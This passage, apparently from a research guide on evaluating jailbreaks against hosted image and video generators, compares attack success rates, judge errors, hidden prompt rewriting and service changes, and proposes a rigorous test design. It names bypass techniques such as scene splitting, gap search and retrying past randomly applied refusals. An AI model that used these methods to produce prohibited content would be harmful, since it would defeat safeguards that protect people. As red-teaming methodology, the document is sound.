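To check a judge before using it, researchers can start with existing labelled videos. *SafeSora* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides human preferences on generated videos and covers 12 subcategories of harm. Researchers would still need to label a sample of their own clips.

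### Brief, small and faint content

Cao and colleagues tested whether five open video models notice harmful footage that people can easily see. They added violent, criminal or pornographic footage to 200 ordinary videos and asked each model whether the video contained that kind of content. The table shows how often, on average, the models wrongly answered "no":

| How the harmful footage appeared | Violence | Crime | Pornography |
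|---|---|---|---|
| Full screen for four seconds | 99% | 91% | 100% |
| In a small part of every frame | 98% | 87% | 76% |
| Semi-transparent in every frame | 93% | 82% | 93% |

Infrequent sampling explains only some of the misses. If a model takes 16 frames from a two-minute video, the frames are 7.5 seconds apart, so a four-second passage has about a 53% chance of appearing in one of them. The models missed the brief footage far more often than this sampling gap would explain. They also missed most of the small and semi-transparent footage, even though it was in every frame.

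Cao and colleagues also tested one model's visual encoder, the component that converts frames into numbers, on its own. It identified the harmful videos in the same set much more accurately than the full model did. The encoder had therefore captured useful information that the rest of the model did not use.

The size of the harmful footage also affected how often models missed it. One model's omission rate fell below 20% in all three categories only when the footage filled at least a quarter of the picture. A hate symbol on a distant wall in a generated clip would usually be much smaller.

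Brief harm should be easier to sample in generated clips because most are much shorter than the videos in this test. In a ten-second clip, 16 frames would have an 80% chance of catching a half-second harmful passage. A current judge may also do much better than the five models tested, which date from 2024, and Cao and colleagues did not test hosted models. Researchers can check this by measuring the judge's true positive rate separately for brief harm, small objects and harm that fills most of the clip.

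A judge's correct "yes" can also be partly luck. When Cao and colleagues asked a model for details of harm it had detected, it often described the wrong scene or gave the wrong time. In one case, it placed the harm more than 102 minutes into a video that lasted under three minutes. Asking for a time and description lets a reviewer check whether the judge found the actual harm.

### Sound and speech

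A judge given only frames cannot detect a spoken threat. A transcript includes the words but leaves out screams, gunshots and tone of voice. *AudioGuard* (2026), a study of audio safeguards, excludes non-speech sounds from one of its tests because transcripts don't capture them. When models judged non-speech clips from the audio itself, GPT-Audio was 45.2% accurate and Audio Flamingo 3 was 23.0% accurate, so a study that adds an audio model may still miss harmful sounds.

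Harm can also come from combining sound and pictures. A voice might say "it's time to get rid of these pests" over footage of people leaving a mosque. The footage is harmless without the voice, and the words could come from a pest control advertisement. Scoring them separately would probably miss the harm, so the judge also needs to assess them together.

Jiang and colleagues found generated video difficult to score automatically. They used three models, Qwen3.5-Omni-Flash, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, to judge the outputs of four generators by majority vote. The judges were unanimous on only 62.29% of outputs, and human reviewers found that they had missed some harm that depended on both sound and pictures.

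The researchers therefore had three trained experts assess all 32,592 outputs. The experts were unanimous on 96.26%, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.933. Since each gave a yes-or-no answer, two experts agreed, on average, on about 97.5% of outputs, compared with about 75% for two of the automatic judges. If each clip lasted ten seconds, it would take about 270 hours in total for each expert to watch every clip once, not counting replays or time to decide.

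Even with careful human labels, the overall success rates are not directly comparable, because some generators were tested on fewer types of input. Overall, jailbreaks succeeded 78.76% of the time against daVinci-MagiHuman and 73.20% against MiniMax-H3, a gap of less than six points. On the three combinations of inputs that both models received, the rates were about 82% and 72%, a gap of over ten points.

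### When each prompt gets only one clip

Miao and colleagues used only 689 of their 5,151 prompts, citing computing costs and blocking by some models. They generated one video per prompt on each model, so their results correspond to ASR-1. Comparing these results with an image study's ASR-4 would make video generators look safer than they are.

*The Temporal Moderation Gap* shows how much extra clips can matter. It used four new seeds for each of 52 prompts about harmful sequences:

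| Method | ASR-1 | ASR-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 12.5% | 32.7% |
| Paraphrasing | 8.2% | 28.8% |
| Scene splitting | 12.0% | 38.5% |
| Gap search | 16.3% | 44.2% |

With one clip per prompt, gap search's expected lead over the plain requests is only about two of the 52 prompts, which could easily be due to chance. With four clips per prompt, gap search succeeded on 23 prompts and the plain requests on 17. That difference is still small for 52 prompts, so ranking the methods reliably would require more prompts as well as repeated clips.

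## Testing hosted services that change

Generating more images or clips for each prompt improves a measurement only if the system stays the same throughout. Researchers can ensure this with a downloaded model but not with a hosted service, because the company can change the model, its filters or its instructions without notice.

### What the tester cannot see or fix

Several hidden factors can raise or lower the measured rate:

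| Factor | Possible effect |
|---|---|
| Model version | A newer model may draw the target concept better, which raises the ASR, or resist the request more, which lowers it |
| Filter settings | A stricter threshold lowers the ASR and blocks more harmless requests |
| Hidden rewriting of the prompt | The new wording may lose the harmful part, so the bypass rate stays high while the ASR falls |
| Random seed | Nobody can reproduce an image exactly, and a single try may succeed or fail by luck |
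| Website or programming interface | The two may use different instructions and filters, so one model can have two rates |
| Account history | Earlier messages may influence later answers, and a restricted account may get more refusals |
| Region | A company may apply different rules in different countries |

Villa, Mirza and Pöpper (2025), in *Exposing the Guardrails*, measured some of these effects on OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrote each request before the generator received it. The researchers scored both versions with OpenAI's moderation tool, which rates text for 11 kinds of harm, and calculated the change:

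Change = (‖R‖ − ‖O‖) / ‖O‖ × 100%

O and R are the lists of 11 scores for the original and rewritten requests, and the bars stand for the length of each list as a vector. For 33 harmful English prompts that DALL-E 3 accepted, the mean change was −64% and the median −84%. The mean is closer to zero because the rewriting softened some prompts much less than others. The scores are for the text, so they do not show how much milder the pictures were.

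Rewriting also complicates ASR-N. If the language model words a request differently each time, four images from one attack prompt come from four different prompts. Villa and colleagues found that DALL-E 3 sometimes rejected a prompt and later accepted the identical prompt, or the reverse, and they suspect the rewriting model's randomness was the cause. Retrying can therefore get past a refusal. If a service refuses a prompt 80% of the time, four tries have a 59% chance of producing at least one image.

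The ChatGPT website explained refusals but did not display the rewritten prompt. The programming interface returned the rewritten prompt but gave only a generic error message for a refusal. Prompt softening was therefore easier to detect through the programming interface, and refusals were easier to classify on the website.

Two versions of a service can have similar refusal rates and still treat many prompts differently. Of 84 prompts, DALL-E 2 rejected 26 and DALL-E 3 rejected 29, but their decisions differed on 19. DALL-E 3's randomness may explain some of those differences.

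### Five outcomes to keep apart

Each request to a hosted service has one of five outcomes. The counts are for an invented test with 1,000 attack prompts and one try each:

| Outcome | What the tester receives | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | A message declining the request or withholding the image | 400 |
| Error | A timeout, a rate limit or a damaged file | 100 |
| Softened image | The requested scene with the prohibited part removed or toned down | 200 |
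| Harmless image | A picture that has lost the point of the request | 180 |
| Harmful image | Prohibited content | 120 |

A study could report the result of this test in at least five ways. The service did not refuse 60.0% of the prompts, and it returned an image for 50.0%. Of those images, 24.0% were harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is 12.0% of all prompts, or 13.3% if the study excludes prompts that led to errors.

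Suppose an update replaces 150 of the refusals with softened images. The share of prompts that return an image rises from 50% to 65%, so the safeguard looks weaker, but the number of harmful images stays the same. OpenAI trained the thinking mode of Images 2.0 to respond this way, so a bypass rate could be especially misleading for that product.

Softened and harmless images are hard to tell apart. A softened image usually means that a safeguard worked, while a harmless one may mean that the attack prompt had already lost its meaning. If the service returns the rewritten prompt, testers can check what changed. They can also run the attack prompt on an unfiltered open model. If that model produces the prohibited content and the service does not, softening is the more likely explanation.

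Errors and refusals are also easy to confuse. Villa and colleagues received three kinds of rejection from DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT: one cited the content policy, one reported a rate limit, and one reported a problem with generating the image. They suspect that the third, though worded like a technical fault, meant an image filter had blocked the result, because it always arrived late enough for an image to have been ready. If 60 of the 100 errors in the example were blocks of this kind and were counted as refusals, the ASR excluding errors would be 12.5% instead of 13.3%.

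*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) sent 161 prompts to each of five generators, which censored about 24% of the 805 attempts. Most often the services refused the prompt, but sometimes they withheld a finished image or displayed a black screen. A script that checks only whether an image arrived could count a black screen as a bypass.

Results from a more recent service show how much the distinction matters. *Mind the Gap* tested six attacks on OpenAI's GPT-image-2, and its percentages fit a sample of 45 prompts. These are the counts with one try per prompt and the multi-headed classifier as judge:

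| Attack | Returned an image | Judge called it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| MMA | 45 | 0 |
| DACA | 42 | 0 |
| FGD-Jail (the paper's own attack) | 42 | 10 |
| SneakyPrompt | 37 | 4 |
| U3-Attack | 37 | 0 |
| PGJ | 35 | 1 |

MMA has a 100% bypass rate but no successes. *Mind the Gap* attributes such results to attack prompts that get past the filter but lose the visual concept. The service may also have softened some requests. For all six attacks, the images' average CLIP similarity to the original prompts was lower on GPT-image-2 than on any of the study's six open-model set-ups. Softening would produce that pattern, but so could a different mix of prompts in the smaller sample.

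### What published tests record

Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, tested four hosted services with prompts that an ordinary user could write. Their records resemble those of two earlier studies:

| Study | Services | Version recorded | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, by hand on their websites | Product names | 1,070 edit sequences from 150 original prompts |
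| Mustafa and colleagues | Gemini, Sora, Grok and Qwen, through public interfaces | Almost only product names | 150 per attack type on each service |
| Zheng and colleagues | DALL-E 3 and Midjourney | DALL-E 3, but no Midjourney version | Ten attack prompts per original, with up to eight images each |

None of the three papers gives the dates of its tests. Mustafa and colleagues acknowledge that results may vary as models are updated, but a reader who repeats their test and gets a different success rate can't tell how much time has passed since the original test or which model version it used.

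Success rates for the five attack types ranged from 49.33% to 74.00%. The average across types ran from 58.2% for Qwen to 63.3% for Grok, a gap about as large as its margin of error. Four of the 20 published percentages would require a half success in 150 attempts (73.67% would be 110.5 successes), so some results must come from a different total or from averaged scores.

Wang and colleagues kept only the original prompts that all four services had refused, and they report a 0% success rate for sending those prompts directly. Unless they sent the prompts again after selecting them, the selection guarantees that figure. Suppose a service refuses each of 1,000 original prompts 80% of the time. About 800 would pass a selection based on one refusal, and about 160 of those would produce an image if sent again. Requiring refusals from four services reduces this error, and sending the selected prompts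 again would measure how much remains.

They also report two success rates for their own attack. On GPT-4o, 62.3% of the edit sequences succeeded, but the attack succeeded on 86% of a sample of 50 original prompts. Each original prompt had about seven sequences on average, so under the second measure the attack had several chances per prompt.

A service can also determine the number of attempts. Midjourney returns at least four images per request, so Zheng and colleagues could not report an ASR-1. In the text, they report an ASR-8 of 6.20% on Midjourney for their attack, JANUS, but the accompanying table lists 2.59%. In the table, 6.20% is the image-filter success rate, which excludes prompts that the text filter blocked.

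### Why results from different months do not give a ranking

Several papers report results for SneakyPrompt on hosted services:

| Service | Measure | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 2 | *SneakyPrompt*'s own measure | 57% |
| DALL-E 3 | ASR-8, Zheng and colleagues | 0.72% |
| Midjourney | ASR-8, Zheng and colleagues | 1.73% |
| GPT-image-2 | ASR-4 with the multi-headed classifier, *Mind the Gap* | 11.11% |
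| GPT-image-2 | ASR-4 with Q16, *Mind the Gap* | 33.33% |

In order of release, the jailbreak success rates for OpenAI's services fall about eightyfold and then rise sharply. No one can tell how much of this comes from changes in safeguards, because the studies also used different prompts, judges and numbers of images. For GPT-image-2, changing only the judge produced a threefold difference in the rate.

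Wang and colleagues nevertheless compare the 57% with the 62.3% that their own attack achieved on GPT-4o. They justify this by saying that DALL-E 2 is the image model inside GPT-4o, but Villa and colleagues report that ChatGPT with GPT-4o sends its requests to DALL-E 3. The two figures therefore probably come from different generators as well as different periods, and a five-point lead is weak evidence that either attack is better.

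Services are just as hard to rank, because one that lets more prompts through does not necessarily produce more harmful images. The 2024 comparison of five generators found that Midjourney blocked the fewest prompts and DALL-E 3, as offered in Microsoft's Bing Image Creator, the most. Wang and colleagues left Midjourney out because more than 85% of their harmful requests got through without an attack. Zheng and colleagues found that more JANUS prompts passed Midjourney's text filter (40.70%, against 12.98% for DALL-E 3), but JANUS had a slightly lower ASR-8 on Midjourney (2.59% against 3.39%).

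### Evidence that services change

The clearest change is a model's withdrawal. According to *Automated Jailbreaking Techniques with DALL-E*, a guide by the testing-software developer Promptfoo, OpenAI retired DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on 12 May 2026. The guide's example therefore no longer runs, and nobody can repeat the DALL-E tests by Villa and colleagues or Zheng and colleagues on OpenAI's service. Wang and colleagues mention an earlier interruption, when Google took Gemini's image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures.

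Smaller changes are harder to document. Zheng and colleagues describe Midjourney's filters as frequently updated, and their experiments took about eight weeks in total. If they tested the attacks one after another, the filters may have changed between attacks.

Their paper also reports JANUS's results on DALL-E 3 twice, once in the main comparison and once in a test of the attack's components:

| Measure | Main comparison | Component test |
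|---|---|---|
| Text-filter success | 12.98% | 9.28% |
| Image-filter success, eight images | 12.62% | 18.56% |
| ASR-8 | 3.39% | 1.39% |

DALL-E 3's filter success rates differ between the two tables, while those of the open model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo are identical. A change in DALL-E 3 between two runs could explain this difference. However, the apparent fall in DALL-E 3's ASR-8 from 3.39% to 1.39% may be an inconsistency in the calculation, because ASR-8 should equal the product of the two filter success rates, which is 1.64% for the first column and 1.72% for the second. The open model's ASR-8 also differs between the tables, at 43.15% in one and 44.50% in the other, even though its filter success rates are the same.

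None of these studies sends the same prompts to the same service on two stated dates, so none gives a before-and-after figure for a change in safeguards. OpenAI came closest by testing Images 2.0 and its successor, Sunburst, on the same prompts, but that test compares two releases and can't detect unannounced changes to either.

### A design that survives change

Researchers can't hold a service still, but they can arrange a test so that a change affects every attack equally and leaves a trace:

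1. Before starting, fix the prompts, the judge, the number of images and the rule for retrying after an error.
2. Divide the original prompts into small blocks. For each prompt, send every attack's version, the unaltered prompt and a similar but harmless request in random order, on the same day.
3. Start a new conversation for each request, and use the same type of account, interface and region throughout.
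4. Save every output, message, rewritten prompt and version label with the time it arrived.
5. Run the same prompts on an open model with fixed weights and seeds.
6. Repeat a random subset of the prompts at the end of the test and again some weeks later.

Alternating between attacks during testing matters most. Suppose two attacks both succeed on 40% of prompts before a filter update and 20% after it. If researchers finish testing one attack before the update and test the other afterwards, the first seems twice as strong. If they alternate between the two, with half of each attack's requests on each side of the update, both succeed about 30% of the time.

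The harmless requests show whether a service whose ASR has fallen also blocks more legitimate prompts. For a prompt about a bar fight, the control might ask for two men playing cards in a bar. If the service now blocks more of both, it has probably become stricter in general. If it blocks more fights but no more card games, it may have become better at telling them apart.

If the open model's results also change, the cause lies in the prompts, the judge or the researchers' own software. The exact version of the open model matters too, so "Stable Diffusion" alone is not an adequate description. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) explains that the developers of Stable Diffusion 2.x filtered inappropriate images out of its training data, and that the release statement for the later SDXL omitted safety information and details of the training data. Mustafa and colleagues name version 1.4 in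 their text but label the results table 1.5.

The subset for later repeats should be chosen at random, because cases selected for past success will tend to succeed less often on any retest. Wang and colleagues reran 40 cases that had succeeded on all four services, this time with an added safety instruction. Their strongest instruction stopped between 93% and 100% of the cases. Some might have failed without it, but probably few would have on the two OpenAI services, where the weakest instruction stopped no more than 3%.

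A repeated test can detect fairly small changes if it compares results prompt by prompt. Suppose 30 of 100 prompts succeed the first time and 20 the second, with 15 changing from success to failure and five the other way. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.04. But on a service that responds unpredictably, some prompts will switch even if the service hasn't changed. Running the same prompts twice on the first day shows how many switches to expect.

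If an attack finds its prompts by searching, researchers should repeat it in two ways. Resending the saved prompts shows whether they still work, and rerunning the search shows whether the method can still find new ones. If a company blocked only the published prompts, those prompts would fail, but a new search might still succeed.

### A stricter service that looks like a weaker attack

In this invented example, researchers test attack A on 200 prompts in March and send the same saved attack prompts again in June. They also test a new attack, B, in June:

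| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A, successes on the service | 80 (40%) | 50 (25%) |
| Attack B, successes on the service | Not tested | 60 (30%) |
| Unaltered prompts, successes on the service | 20 (10%) | 6 (3%) |
| Harmless requests, refused by the service | 4 (2%) | 18 (9%) |
| Attack A, successes on the open model | 90 (45%) | 90 (45%) |

The service had become stricter since March. Unaltered prompts also succeeded less often on it, and it refused more harmless requests. The attack prompts were identical and worked as well as before on the open model, where the same judge scored them. The first row alone therefore doesn't show that attack A had weakened or that the March result was wrong.

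The ranking of the attacks also depends on the date. A's published success rate is higher than B's, at 40% against 30%. In June, B succeeded on ten more prompts than A. That is a gap of five points between two sets of 200, with a margin of error of about nine points, so the test does not establish which attack is stronger.

### What developers can measure

A developer can run its generator with the filters off, record what each filter catches and count what remains, as OpenAI did for Images 2.0 in April 2026. An outsider sees only the final response, so a refusal or a safe picture gives little information about which safeguard worked. The same is true of Sora 2, which also has several separate checks.

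Even a developer's own figures may not be comparable over time. In its next card, OpenAI reported a rate of 1.64% for Images 2.0, well above the April result of 0.9%. The April result has a 95% interval of about 0.6% to 1.3%, so chance in that test alone is unlikely to explain the difference. The prompts, the grader or the safeguards may have changed, and outsiders can't check which.

They also can't check how hard the test prompts were, whether the unnamed grader makes the same mistakes as the filters, or whether users still get the safeguards that OpenAI tested. An independent test measures only how often particular prompts produce harmful images on particular days. Developers could make such tests more useful by giving each combination of model and filters a dated label, announcing changes, and letting auditors rescore a sample of the images.

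### Terms of service, bans and disclosure

A company's terms may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, even for research, so testers should read the terms first and get written permission where they need it. The company may give approved researchers an account with different filters or limits, which can affect the results, so testers should report what kind of access they had.

A ban partway through a test can also distort the attack success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of prompts, but the company suspends the account after 700 of 1,000 requests. Counting the last 300 as refusals would give a rate of 14%. Those requests never tested the safeguards, so the study should report them separately. Opening new accounts to continue may break the company's terms of service again, and it adds another difference between the early and late results.

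A service can also restrict only part of a tester's access. When Villa and colleagues changed how their software connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's systems classified it as a bot and stopped sending it the live updates that a browser received. A tester who had not compared the two connections might have mistaken the missing updates for the service's normal behaviour.

Researchers who find a serious weakness should tell the company before publishing. Villa and colleagues reported a flaw that exposed hidden details of ChatGPT's image generation, and OpenAI's security team acknowledged it. The company may change its safeguards after a report, so running a short repeat test first, if it can be done safely, gives testers a cleaner baseline. If the weakness puts people at immediate risk, testers should report it at once and record the date.

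Publishing the attack prompts lets others check the result but also helps people who want to misuse them. Wang and colleagues released their dataset, while Mustafa and colleagues chose not to publish exhaustive prompt lists. A middle course is to publish the outcome for every prompt and share the wording only with the company and with researchers who agree to conditions.

### What a report must state

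- The definition of success, including whether the image must match the original prompt, and the denominator
- The source and number of original prompts, and how many the researchers removed and why
- The attack prompts' origin, the number of search queries, and whether later tests reused saved prompts
- The number of images per prompt and the rule for combining their verdicts
- The service, interface, version label, settings, account type and region
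- The first and last dates of testing, and the order in which the attacks ran
- Separate counts of refusals, errors, softened images, harmless images and harmful images
- The rule for retries, and any ban, rate limit or announced update during the test
- The judge's name, version, instructions and threshold, its error rates on these images, and the method of human review
- Results for the unaltered prompts and the harmless requests with the same number of tries
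- The exact version of the open reference model, and its results
- The results of repeated tests, with dates
- Confidence intervals that treat images from one prompt as related
- The date of disclosure to the company, its response, and any material the researchers withheld
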